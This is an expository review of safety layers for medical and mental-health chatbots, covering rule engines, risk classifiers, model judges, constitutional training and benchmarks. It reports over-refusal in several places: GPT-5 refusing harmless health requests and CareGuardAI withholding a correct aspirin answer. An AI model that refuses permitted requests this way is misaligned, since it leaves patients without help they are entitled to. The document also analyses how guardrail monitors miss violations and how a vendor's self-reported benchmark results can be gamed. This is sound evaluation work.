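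*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) divides a consultation into nine stages: start, collecting symptoms, diagnosis, planning, prescribing, review, follow-up, completed and aborted. The software rejects any move between stages that is not on its list. Permitted moves can also have conditions, such as a confidence of at least 0.7 to leave the diagnosis stage. The system calculates confidence by adding two certainty scores, one for the wording of the model's output (weighted 0.3) and one for its meaning (weighted 0.7). With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the total is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69, so the consultation stays in diagnosis. There is also a fallback based on the number of turns. If it moves long conversations on regardless of confidence, patients who struggle to explain themselves would get the weakest check.

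The framework's rule on prescriptions is:

`always ( prescribe → eventually ( review OR aborted ) )`

"Eventually" sets no deadline. A patient could take the tablets on Monday and the review could follow on Friday without breaking the rule. A monitor can't report a violation while the consultation is still open either, because the review might yet come. The framework's timeouts help by ending consultations that stall. A backward-looking rule would be safer: *send a prescription only if someone has reviewed it and nobody has changed it since.*

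Engineers can completely check a state machine with a few stages before anyone uses it, proving which moves between stages are possible. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) provides 832 clinical rule sets and state machines for this purpose, some of which span several visits. It contrasts such proofs with ordinary guardrails, for which developers can report only a pass rate on a sample of cases. But a proof about stages covers only the moves between them, so the model could still tell a patient with angina that she has heartburn during the stage for collecting symptoms.

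In *Do You Understand How I Feel?*, Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) modelled therapy sessions as a machine whose moves have probabilities estimated from real counselling transcripts, then simulated different strategies for the therapist. If the therapist always made the move expected to improve the patient's mood most, the chance of a sufficiently positive ending was between 20% and 29%. With random moves it was between 17% and 26%, so the simulation showed little difference between the two strategies. This kind of analysis can help a team design a chatbot, but it cannot stop a bad reply in a live session.

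### Turning instructions into policy code

Hospitals already have written policies for who may change a patient's record and how. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate such a policy, along with the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program then checked the translation for errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether it kept the original meaning. When the agent proposes a tool call, the Cedar engine allows or denies it.

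The policy had 88 rules, of which an earlier team had coded 23 by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of agents working with medical records. Their version of the policy blocked all 99 runs in which an agent under attack tried to write to a record, but it also blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to write during an ordinary task. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. A live agent could ask for confirmation and carry on, so it would probably trigger fewer blocks, but the replay can't show how many. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protection that is too strict.

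Cedar can deny only tool calls. An agent that tells a patient to double her insulin makes no call, so no policy applies. Cedar also doesn't store earlier events, so it can check their order only if other software supplies the history as facts. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), enforces rules about order, such as "authenticate before accessing data", while the model is still writing the tool call.

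Mondl and colleagues' system blocks the agent's actions if the policy engine fails. This is sensible for changes to a record, but a call that summons help for a patient who has overdosed should still go through.

### Deadlines

A monitor can block a forbidden act, but it can't block a failure to act. If a rule requires a handover to a clinician within four minutes, the monitor detects the violation only when the four minutes have passed and the user is still waiting.

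In SLEEC@run.time, the system presented in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, a rule can require an action "within" a given time, "otherwise" a second action. For example, an operator could write "hand over to a clinician within 4 minutes, otherwise phone the duty supervisor." The system observes a robot and its surroundings, evaluates the rules on a model that runs alongside the robot, and makes the robot carry out the resulting action. Developers can add or remove rules without redesigning the robot.

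They tested it with nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. One rule applies when a patient stops exercising. The robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, unless she did too few repetitions. In that case it encourages her or, if it has already done so, asks her on its screen what she would like to do. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

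This rule also depends on the trace, because the robot has to remember whether it has encouraged the patient. The developers' explanation of the rule contradicts their order of priority. Under that order, the last clause that applies should override the others, so a patient who hurts her knee on the first repetition would get a nurse immediately. But the developers write that the robot checks for physical problems only after encouraging the patient. They do say that the robot's main program should handle severe problems, outside these rules.

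### Risk that builds up over several turns

Consent is easy to track because it is a distinct event, but suicidal risk may show only across several messages. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, designed a layer for this problem at the company Sword Health. A small classifier processes each new message and all the earlier ones. If it detects a risk of harm to the user or others, a second model assesses whether the risk is real or the user is speaking figuratively. If it confirms the risk, the layer gives the assistant a clinical protocol to follow in its reply.

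Five psychologists labelled 662 simulated conversations, some of which used the layer. The layer detected 92% of the risky conversations and correctly passed 85% of the safe ones. It also raised the estimated chance of an appropriate response to risk from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat.

The layer often flagged risks later than the psychologists did. Among 264 risky conversations, it first flagged a risk at the same turn as the psychologists in 146, one turn later in 37, and at least two turns later in 55. It was early in five and apparently never flagged the remaining 21. Some of this delay reflects uncertainty about which turn to flag, because when more than one psychologist saw a risk, they chose the same turn only 61% of the time.

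Most of the simulated conversations were risky, unlike most real ones. If one conversation in a hundred involved a risk, then among 10,000 conversations the layer would flag about 92 of the 100 risky ones and 1,485 of the 9,900 safe ones, or about 16 false alarms for each correct flag. Areias and colleagues did not measure how the layer affects replies in safe conversations.

### What each design can stop

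Delay comes from computing time and from waiting for enough evidence to decide. Checking C-Trace's rules takes very little computing time, but extraction can take much longer if a language model does it, as in Lyu and colleagues' layer.

| Design | What it observes | What it can stop | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Trace | Messages, tool calls, consents and erasures | A reply or tool call, before it takes effect | Typically about 2 microseconds per event for the rules |
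| TemporalGuard | The conversation so far | A turn that breaks a rule about earlier turns | No wait for later events |
| Nine-stage consultation | The current stage and the confidence scores | A move out of order, but not a bad reply within a stage | Decides at each move |
| Cedar policies | The proposed tool call and any facts supplied with it | A tool call, but not a reply | Decides before the call runs |
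| SLEEC@run.time | The robot's sensors, the user's answers and the time | A robot's action, which it can replace with another | Negligible in its developers' tests |
| Areias and colleagues' layer | The new message and all earlier ones | Nothing directly, as it only guides the next reply | At least one turn late in 35% of risky conversations; computing time not measured |

A service could record each alarm from such a classifier as an event in a trace, and a "since" rule would keep the crisis protocol on until a clinician had assessed the user. Someone who writes "I feel calm now, I've sorted everything out" after weeks of despair would still get a careful reply, because a cheerful message would not cancel the earlier alarm.

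This would work only if the classifier had flagged one of the user's earlier messages and the operator had kept that alarm between conversations, which Areias and colleagues did not test. False alarms would also persist, so clinicians would need time to clear them.

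## Should rules be applied by logic or by a language model?

Suppose a hospital's assistant is not allowed to give doses, and the hospital now wants to let it repeat the dose printed on a packet of paracetamol. If the rules are code that runs on extracted facts, an engineer adds a clause to the formula and a new question for the fact extractor. If a model judge applies the rules, someone adds a sentence to its instructions. If the check is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, the hospital has to collect new examples and retrain it. If the developer trained the rule into the assistant, the hospital can only ask the developer to change it.

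| Design | Who writes the rules | What changing a rule takes | What an auditor or a blocked user can learn | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code on extracted facts | Clinicians decide, engineers encode | An edit to a formula, and often a new extractor question | Which rule fired, and on which facts | The extractor reports a false fact |
| Model judge | Anyone who can write clear instructions | An edit to the text and a new round of tests | A reason written by the model, which may not be what produced the verdict | The model misapplies a rule or an exception |
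| Classifier | Whoever defines the categories and labels the examples | New examples and retraining | A category and a score | Messages unlike the training examples |
| Rules trained into the assistant | The model's developer | Retraining the assistant | Usually nothing, because no separate check leaves a record | The rule makes a bad reply less likely but doesn't rule it out |

The choice between logic and a model judge is narrower than it sounds, because the fact extractor is usually a language model too.

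### Do models follow the rules they are given?

An operator who gives a judge a list of rules expects the verdict to depend on those rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in two ways in *LPG*. They first shuffled the list, which should make no difference. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail built to apply whatever rules an operator supplies, fell from 81.65% to 74.23%. They then took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard's verdict changed to safe in 36% of cases. The verdict of Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, changed in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering.

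If DynaGuard ran the hospital's layer, the layer might still block doses after the hospital deleted its ban on them. With code, deleting a rule removes its whole effect, and the order of the rules matters only where their writers have given some rules priority.

Li and colleagues propose that a guardrail should name the clause behind each verdict, and they trained one to do so. On one test, it was 96.85% accurate, compared with 81.65% for DynaGuard-8B. But on the test with shuffled lists and deleted rules, where naming the clause ought to help most, the two scored almost the same (72.19% and 71.82%).

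These models are small, but *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave much larger ones 1,000 conversations and asked them to list every rule that each conversation broke. At the basic level, each conversation came with about 16 independent rules. The second level had about 29, including exceptions that work like defeaters and conditions that make another rule stricter. The third level expressed the rules in invented terms so that models could not rely on familiar ideas of safety. GPT-5.5 listed all the broken rules correctly in 54.0% of cases at the basic level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

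These scores understate how well the models apply individual rules. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole list right in about 52% of cases with 16 rules and 31% with 29. Some apparent mistakes may also be errors in the answer key, which other language models produced by majority vote, though experts agreed with more than 90% of the sample they checked. Still, exceptions seem to add some difficulty. Among the rules that either GPT-5.5 or the answer key marked as broken, the two disagreed on 10.3% at the basic level and 15.3% at the next.

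The typical errors would matter in health care. GPT-5.5 sometimes concluded that the chatbot endorsed a claim the chatbot had only quoted or had denied. Models also applied exceptions too readily because one phrase resembled the exception's condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled that condition out. The hospital's judge might similarly allow "take eight tablets" because the reply also mentions the packet.

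Asking about one rule at a time, together with whatever affects it, helped a good deal at the level with exceptions. GPT-5.5's share of fully correct lists rose from 35.3% to 51.5%, and that of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open guardrail model, rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. With independent rules, however, GPT-5.5's share fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. So splitting up the task seems to help mainly where rules interact, and code can handle interactions without error. As with the fact extractor, an operator could ask the model whether the reply gives a dose and, separately, whether it only repeats the label, then let code combine the answers.

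### Classifiers trained on examples

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to label each user message as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others, using the conversation so far as context. Psychologists helped define these categories. Both "I'm drowning in work" and an account of an old trauma count as safe. A language model labelled the training data, which consisted of 5,812 messages from simulated conversations.

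For the test, ten psychologists played patients and three others labelled 1,134 of their messages. The best classifier scored a risky message higher than a safe one 98.2% of the time. When set to catch 90% of risky messages, it wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe ones, compared with 6.6% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a general safety classifier from Meta. Only about 42 of the messages were risky, so this setting would produce about 38 correct flags and 34 false alarms. That ratio is workable if a flag only brings up a crisis number, but poor if it ends the conversation.

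In simulated crises, adding the smaller MindGuard classifier to a chatbot built on GLM-4.6 cut the share of crises the chatbot failed to act on from 25.1% to 7.6%. GLM-4.6 also labelled the training data and judged the results, so any blind spot it has could affect the chatbot, the labels and the evaluation.

Classifiers can do much worse on text unlike their training data. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, built a classifier to detect suicide risk. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports near-perfect results on 1,200 synthetic examples, but the classifier caught only about 89% of a smaller handwritten set of indirect and coded messages. A service most needs a classifier for these messages, since a word search can find the direct ones.

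The size of the drop is hard to predict. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that, on conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 ranked risky conversations above safe ones 69.5% of the time, while another general classifier, Qwen3Guard, did so 99.7% of the time. That test used the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, which also did badly in Farinhas and colleagues' test (74.0%, against 97.0% for the larger version). An operator therefore has to test the exact version it plans to use on messages from its own users.

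### Model-based medical guardrails

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs other models before and after GPT-4o-mini, which writes the reply. A small "controller" model sorts the patient's question into a risk category and asks about missing facts, such as pregnancy. A fixed table turns the result into instructions for GPT-4o-mini, such as "do not prescribe". Two model judges then score the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for invented claims. If either score is above 2, GPT-4o-mini revises the draft, up to three times. If either score is still above 2 after that, the system sends a standard refusal.

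The baseline was GPT-4o-mini with a generic prompt. On 466 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, adding the controller reduced the safety violation rate from 19.7% to 2.8% and raised "refusal compliance" from 82.4% to 98.9%. Refusal compliance means declining to give restricted advice and sending the patient elsewhere, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

In one example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The baseline tells her to consult her healthcare provider, and explains that doctors may recommend low-dose aspirin for women at risk of pre-eclampsia but that regular or high doses are usually inadvisable. Nasarian and colleagues count this as prescribing medication. CareGuardAI tells her that aspirin is sometimes used but can carry risks, and that she should ask her obstetrician or midwife. The baseline answer is more useful,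 and it is correct according to the guidelines the paper cites. Lyu and colleagues' medication check would probably pass it, since it gives no amount and doesn't tell her to take anything. The fall in violations therefore reflects fewer helpful replies as well as fewer dangerous ones. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may refer low-risk questions unnecessarily.

They also report that 98.7% of the full system's replies to these questions were fit to release, compared with 84.5% for the baseline. But a reply counted as fit to release if the system's own two judges gave it low scores, which is also the system's condition for releasing a reply. No clinician reviewed the results. The system took about 13.8 seconds per question.

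*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a single judge trained to have more medical skill. Its developers trained the model on the output of a general medical guardrail and six specialist models, for tasks such as checking a calculation or deciding whether a guideline applies. In one example, a reply cites a guideline to recommend a statin for a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195, but the guideline excludes levels above 190. The statin may still be right for him, but the stated reason is wrong. Checking a fixed set of extracted facts would catch this error only if someone had thought to include that guideline.

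The developers also trained the model to follow rules by having it pick the rule that best explained why one reply was safe and another was not. They reworded the rules to keep it from memorising them. On their own benchmark, the mean F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe replies caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 82.3% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 82.4% for the one with 9 billion and 87.4% for the one with 27 billion.

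LingSante MedGuard gives a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" with a written reason. The verdict is "unsafe" if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern unresolved. This fail-closed policy is built into the model, so users would have to retrain the model to change it, whereas Lyu and colleagues could apply a different policy to the facts they have stored.

### Rules trained into the assistant

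Constitutional AI is a training method that starts from a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model answers a question, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then picks the answer in each of many pairs that better fits the principles, and a second round of training makes answers like those more likely. The assistant's later replies to users are not checked against the list.

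Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, wrote specific and vague versions of four principles for mental health. For example, one principle's specific version was to include crisis resources such as the 988 line, while its vague version was to "ensure access to critical resources". They trained a small Llama model on each version. Evaluators then scored the models' answers to 100 questions on five guidelines, with up to 10 points per guideline.

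| Model | Total (of 50) | Consistency in critical situations (of 10) | Crisis resources (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no principles | 13.74 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 1 billion, vague principles | 18.29 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| 3 billion, no principles | 19.92 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| 1 billion, specific principles | 24.08 | 2.69 | 2.91 |

Specific wording did better than both vague wording and tripling the model's size. But the score for crisis resources stayed below 3, even though one of only four principles named the crisis line. Once a layer has recognised a crisis, it can insert the line's number every time.

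These models are tiny by current standards, and a large one would probably learn the principles much better. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that the largest models tested became harmless assistants after training on a single general principle, though detailed lists still gave finer control over particular harms. *C3AI* (2025) reports that principles describing a desired behaviour match people's choices better than prohibitions or descriptions of character, and concludes that conflicts between principles are inevitable. A clinician can read how a rule base settles such a conflict, because a defeater records it, but cannot read how training settled it in a model's parameters.

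One advantage of training over the other designs is that it affects every sentence the assistant writes. A layer can block a cold reply or add a phone number to it, but it can't make the assistant ask a gentle question three messages earlier. The main drawback of training is that it is hard to update. Lyu, Song and colleagues note that fixed principles may not keep up with clinical guidelines.

Companies that sell mental-health assistants publish some details of their safeguards, but not always the rules. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, whose developers trained it on de-identified psychotherapy data and experts' annotations, partly so that it could detect and respond to suicide risk. SonderMind (2026) has released 200 test conversations for checking what users write and 100 for checking what its assistant replies, each with the expected result. But it withholds the instructions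 that its guardrails use, to protect its system. Secrecy may make the guardrails harder to evade, but it also prevents outside clinicians from objecting to a rule before it affects someone.

### The case for logic and the case for models

Rules applied by logic give repeatable verdicts, as supporters often point out, but a model judge can be repeatable too. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, the model judge gave identical verdicts in three runs with random sampling switched off.

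A better argument for logic is that people can predict what an edit will do. When the clinicians added self-harm to the conditions that require a crisis number, the team applied the new rule to stored facts and found that it changed 5 of 294 outcomes. The judge received the same change as text, but it still did not require a crisis number in 36 conversations where a self-harm context was the layer's only reason for requiring one. The extractor may have been wrong about some of those contexts, but the team could check each one.

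The best argument for models is that danger rarely takes the form a rule-writer expected. A model judge can consider the whole message, including irony and details that nobody wrote a question about. In the matched comparison, the judge raised far fewer false alarms about crises than the layer did. A wrong fact also does more damage when code acts on it without checking it, and C-Trace's consent rule failed more often as its extractor missed more data.

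A judge model can also give a written reason for its verdict, which may point an auditor to the right sentence. But DynaGuard often gave the same verdict after the rule behind it was removed, so an auditor should treat a model's stated reason as a claim to check. The facts from an extractor are also a model's claims, but each is small enough to check against the text in a few seconds.

On balance, code should apply any rule whose facts a model can extract reliably, because a language-model judge adds little there and makes the result harder to check. When the hard part is understanding the person, as with hints that someone is suicidal, a judge or a classifier should decide whether there is a risk, rather than code working from a few extracted facts.

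### Combining the designs

*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026) compared a classifier with a model judge on 1,000 texts for a clinical assistant. The texts came in pairs of similar length and subject, one acceptable and one that broke exactly one of four rules. The classifier was right on 98.9% of the texts and took 39 milliseconds per text. The judge, a Gemini model, was right on 99.2% and took 569 milliseconds, and the two made no mistakes in common.

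| Rule | Violations caught by the classifier | Violations caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No personal identifiers | 100% | 100% |
| No diagnosis or prescription | 98.7–99.3% | 96.7% |
| Readable by a ten-year-old | 93.3–95.3% | 98.7% |
| No endorsing criticism of the clinic | 100% | 100% |

The number of violations missed depends heavily on how the classifier and the judge are combined. In one arrangement, a text was blocked only if the classifier flagged it and the judge confirmed the flag. One version of the classifier had missed 9 of the 500 violations on its own and the judge had missed 7. Together they missed all 16, because each could clear a text that the other would have stopped. In a better arrangement, the classifier decided the cases it was confident about and sent the judge only the remaining 1.9% to 6.2%. This missed three to six violations and blocked no acceptable texts.

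Another Gemini model wrote most of the texts, and no clinician reviewed all of them, so real conversations would be harder. The classifier also needed training on the operator's own rules. In a separate test of medical requests, an untrained version's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 80.1% when Broyde and Joshi removed telltale words such as "skip" and "fake". The judge's accuracy fell less, from 93.6% to 89.5%.

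Having a second model confirm a classifier's flags can still be worthwhile when false alarms are the main problem. Areias and colleagues tested their classifier with and without this step on a public set of labelled conversations. Confirmation cut false alarms from 10.0% to 1.6% of safe items and reduced detection only from 88.8% to 87.7%.

For a crisis, the operator could use both arrangements. A flag from either component would be enough to show a crisis number, which is a minor interruption for the user, but both would have to agree before the system replaced the reply. Ash's design is close to this. Its trained model handles risk in the conversation, while a separate classifier reads only the user's messages and can show a banner with crisis resources whatever the model writes. SonderMind also distinguishes showing resources while the conversation continues from blocking the reply.

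The four duties would then divide roughly as follows:

| Duty | Who or what reads the text | What applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and consent | Mostly nobody, since a clock and a consent log supply the facts; a model for questions such as "are you real?" | Code |
| Privacy | Pattern matching for identifiers; a model for health details in ordinary prose | Code |
| Accuracy | An extractor for doses and instructions; a medical judge for claims, calculations and omissions | Code for fixed bans, the judge for the rest |
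| Referral | A classifier on every message, and a judge for the doubtful ones | Code, which inserts the right number and keeps the deadline |

On 1,664 clinical queries, half of which contained identifiers, Broyde and Joshi's pattern matching raised one false alarm and missed about 24 of the 832 identifiers. A simple word-based classifier made about five errors in total. An operator could run both, since each takes less than a millisecond.

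The operator also has to decide what users see when a rule blocks the assistant's draft. In Lyu and colleagues' layer, the fallback messages were placeholders awaiting the clinicians' approval, and the team did not evaluate them. A classifier's score gives the user nothing to act on, but when code applies the rule, the message can give the true reason, for example that the draft contained a dose, and refer the user to a pharmacist who can confirm the right one.

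## How is an ethical layer tested?

A hospital must answer five questions to find out whether its ethical layer works. Each question needs its own test, because a layer can pass one test and fail another.

| Question | How to test it | What evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules consistent? | Software searches for situations in which the rules conflict | Strong for a few published rule sets, such as Lyu and colleagues' |
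| Are they the right rules? | Clinicians and patients who did not write the rules judge particular cases | Thin, and experts often disagree |
| Does the layer extract the facts correctly? | People label the same texts, and the operator compares the answers | Some for users' messages, little for replies |
| Does the whole system behave? | Benchmarks and simulated conversations, run with the layer on and off | Plenty for language models, much less for layers |
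| Do users fare better? | Randomised trials with real users | A few trials of assistants, apparently none of a layer |

Consistency is the easiest property to establish. Lyu and colleagues report that clinicians can use the solver to recheck every revision of their rule base within seconds. Their evidence on extraction is much weaker. They compared the extractor's answers with clinicians' labels only for the user's message. For the reply, the only independent check was the text search for a crisis number, so nobody has measured how often the extractor recognises a dose. A hospital could fill this gap by having pharmacists label a few hundred replies, including some with misspelt drug names and doses written out in words.

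### Agreement between experts

To find out whether the rules are right, an operator has to compare the layer's decisions with those of experts, who may not agree with each other. The percentage of cases on which the experts agree can be misleading. If two clinicians each pick 5% of messages at random and label them relevant to medication, they will agree on about 90% of all messages, because both will usually say "not relevant".

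Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

The figures that Lyu and colleagues published for their medication check imply the following table for the 94 messages:

| | Clinician B: relevant | Clinician B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: relevant | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Clinician A: not relevant | 0 | 89 | 89 |
| Total | 4 | 90 | 94 |

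The observed agreement is (4 + 89) / 94 = 0.989. For chance agreement, we multiply the two clinicians' totals for each answer, which gives (5 × 4 + 89 × 90) / 94² = 0.909. Kappa is therefore (0.989 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909), or about 0.88.

That is high, but it depends on very few cases. If the clinicians had disagreed about one more of the five relevant messages, raw agreement would have dropped by only one percentage point, but kappa to 0.74. For the referral check, they agreed on 81% of messages, but kappa was only 0.50.

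A layer that perfectly copied one clinician's view of referral would match the other clinician's view 81% of the time, and nobody could say that the remaining 19% were errors. Where the clinicians disagree, a rule records a decision about how the service will act. A test can show whether the layer carries out that decision, but not whether the decision was correct.

An operator should report results separately for cases on which the experts agreed and cases they disputed. A wrong verdict on an agreed case is a fault to repair. On disputed cases, the layer's response can depend on how serious a mistake would be. It seems reasonable to add a referral line even when only one of two clinicians wants it, but to block a reply only when nearly all clinicians would.

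### HealthBench and physician-written rubrics

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for judging the last reply in each. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

For the woman who gets heartburn on the stairs, a physician might give 10 points for mentioning the heart, 7 for urging prompt assessment and 3 for using plain language, and subtract 8 for advising her to wait. A reply that mentions the heart in plain language but suggests waiting three weeks would score (10 + 3 − 8) / 20 = 25%.

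When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. On a harder set of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 reached 46% three months later. Newer models probably score higher.

HealthBench's score is an average, so a model can do well overall and still give some dangerous replies. Long replies may also score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Zhang and colleagues point out that HealthBench emphasizes the quality of replies over whether models refuse at the right times. An operator could still use it to measure how much a layer reduces that quality, by scoring the same assistant with and without the layer. If the layer replaced a good answer with a crisis hotline number, the reply would lose most of its points.

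*DistressBench* (2026) tests how models respond to suicide and self-harm, using 718 tasks in 23 subcategories, each with its own scoring criteria. Experts wrote the user's messages in advance, so every model receives the same ones, but the messages cannot adapt to the model's replies. A safety filter responded to signs of agitation but flagged only 12 of 114 cases in the category for prior suicide attempts and 1 of 120 in the category for planning and preparation.

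### VERA-MH and simulated users

In VERA-MH, the user does react. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, which works in three steps:

1. A language model plays a user, following one of 100 personas. Clinicians set the mix at 30 with high suicide risk, 30 with medium risk, 30 with low risk and 10 with none. Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns.
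2. A second model judges each conversation in five areas: detecting risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of an AI. It answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about particular failings. Within each area the worst failings come first, and the first "yes" fixes the rating.
3. Software adds up how often the chatbot's conduct in each area was best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful.

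The questions help with repairs because they identify the failing that caused a bad rating. When the judge received the whole rubric at once, Belli and colleagues could not tell why it gave a particular rating.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested an earlier version, with ten personas, on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. A model judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. A majority view is steadier than any one person's, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the judge was more reliable than a clinician. When the researchers treated the judge as a fourth rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

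According to the judge, the chatbots failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in half of the conversations, and in at least 11 of the 90 they gave no specific, valid 24-hour crisis service. Depending on the model, the judges failed to flag between 15% and 23% of the cases that a majority of the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one saw best practice where the other saw a high potential for harm.

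The simulated users are another weakness. The researchers told them how openly to disclose their suicidal thoughts, but clinicians who read the conversations saw the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. A layer is most likely to miss guarded users. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays. In it, six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases.

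VERA-MH also tests only the text of the replies, not pop-ups or handovers to a person, which are two of the most important things a layer may do in a crisis. Its personas mainly reflect people in the United States, and the test exists only in English.

Nearly all of VERA-MH's developers work for Spring Health, a company that sells mental health care. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew reports that Spring Health's assistant scored 82 out of 100, up from 76 before the company revised what the assistant does between detecting a risk and handing over to a clinician. The company helped write the test, ran it on its own product and then adjusted the product to do better, though the change may well have helped users too. Belli and colleagues themselves warn that self-reported results can be gamed unless an independent body verifies the version and settings.

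### Health-ORSC-Bench and over-refusal

A layer that answered every message with a crisis number would rarely say anything dangerous, so an operator also has to test a layer on harmless requests. Health-ORSC-Bench is a large collection of harmless health requests, and Lyu and colleagues tested their layer on 500 prompts from it.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 2,306 harmful health prompts as safe ones that still looked suspicious. They kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven moderation models judged harmless. They then tested 30 models on these prompts and formed a hard set of 1,000 that at least ten of the models had refused. A keyword search flags refusals, and a separate model judges whether each reply contains at least a partial answer.

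| Model | Refused, hard set | Refused, self-harm prompts in the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 39.4% |
| Meditron 7B, a medical model | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0% |

The hard set contains only prompts that many of these models had already refused, so high refusal rates were inevitable. These percentages therefore do not show how often the models refuse in ordinary use.

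The rewritten prompts are also probably not all harmless. The human annotators checked whether a sample of the original harmful prompts was in the right category, not whether the rewritten ones were safe. One rewritten prompt is a request for a scheme to reframe the colours in skin images so that they support an "illusory" story about a mole. Fifteen models refused, which seems right because the prompt reads like a request for help faking medical evidence. Some of the blocks that Lyu and colleagues counted against their layer may have been right for the same reason.

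The keyword search probably overcounts refusals too. GPT, Gemini and Claude models had high rates of both refusals and useful answers, which suggests that the search counted as refusals many replies that declined one part of a request and answered the rest.

Results from one benchmark often do not carry over to another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that several models refused far more often on a test with prompts such as "How do I kill a Python process?" than on a test of borderline intent. Two model judges agreed closely on what counted as over-refusal (kappa 0.847), but their verdicts on borderline harmful replies were only weakly correlated (0.356). An operator can therefore let a model count refusals, but needs clinicians to judge the borderline replies.

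The evidence is mixed on whether safer models must refuse more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier general benchmark in which safety and over-refusal rose together, with a correlation of 0.878. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation across 72 models between how often they carried out harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions.

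### Why most alarms are false

Crises usually make up a far larger share of benchmark messages than of real traffic, so a flagged message is less likely to be a real crisis in use than in testing. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages come from people in crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 5,085 messages, of which 90 would come from people in crisis.

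| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or about one in 57. The same detector would look excellent on a benchmark with 100 crises and 100 harmless messages, where 90 of its 95 alarms would be real.

If the layer blocks every flagged reply, 4,995 people lose an answer they could safely have had, about 55 for each person in crisis whom the detector finds. Adding a referral line to the same replies gives those people a sentence they don't need, which most operators could accept. So the layer should normally respond to a flag like this by adding help to the reply, and block only when the reply itself contains something dangerous, such as a method of self-harm.

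Human review of every alarm would take about 254 hours at three minutes each. If the 100,000 messages arrived in one day, the hospital would need more than 30 reviewers working full shifts, and a person in crisis might wait behind dozens of false alarms. A second check that kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones would leave reviewers with about 580 alarms, of which 81 would be real. But the system would miss 19 crises instead of 10, so the referral line should still appear after the first check flags a message.

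Low base rates also make small tests uninformative. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless messages may still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In this example, a 1% rate would produce 999 false alarms.

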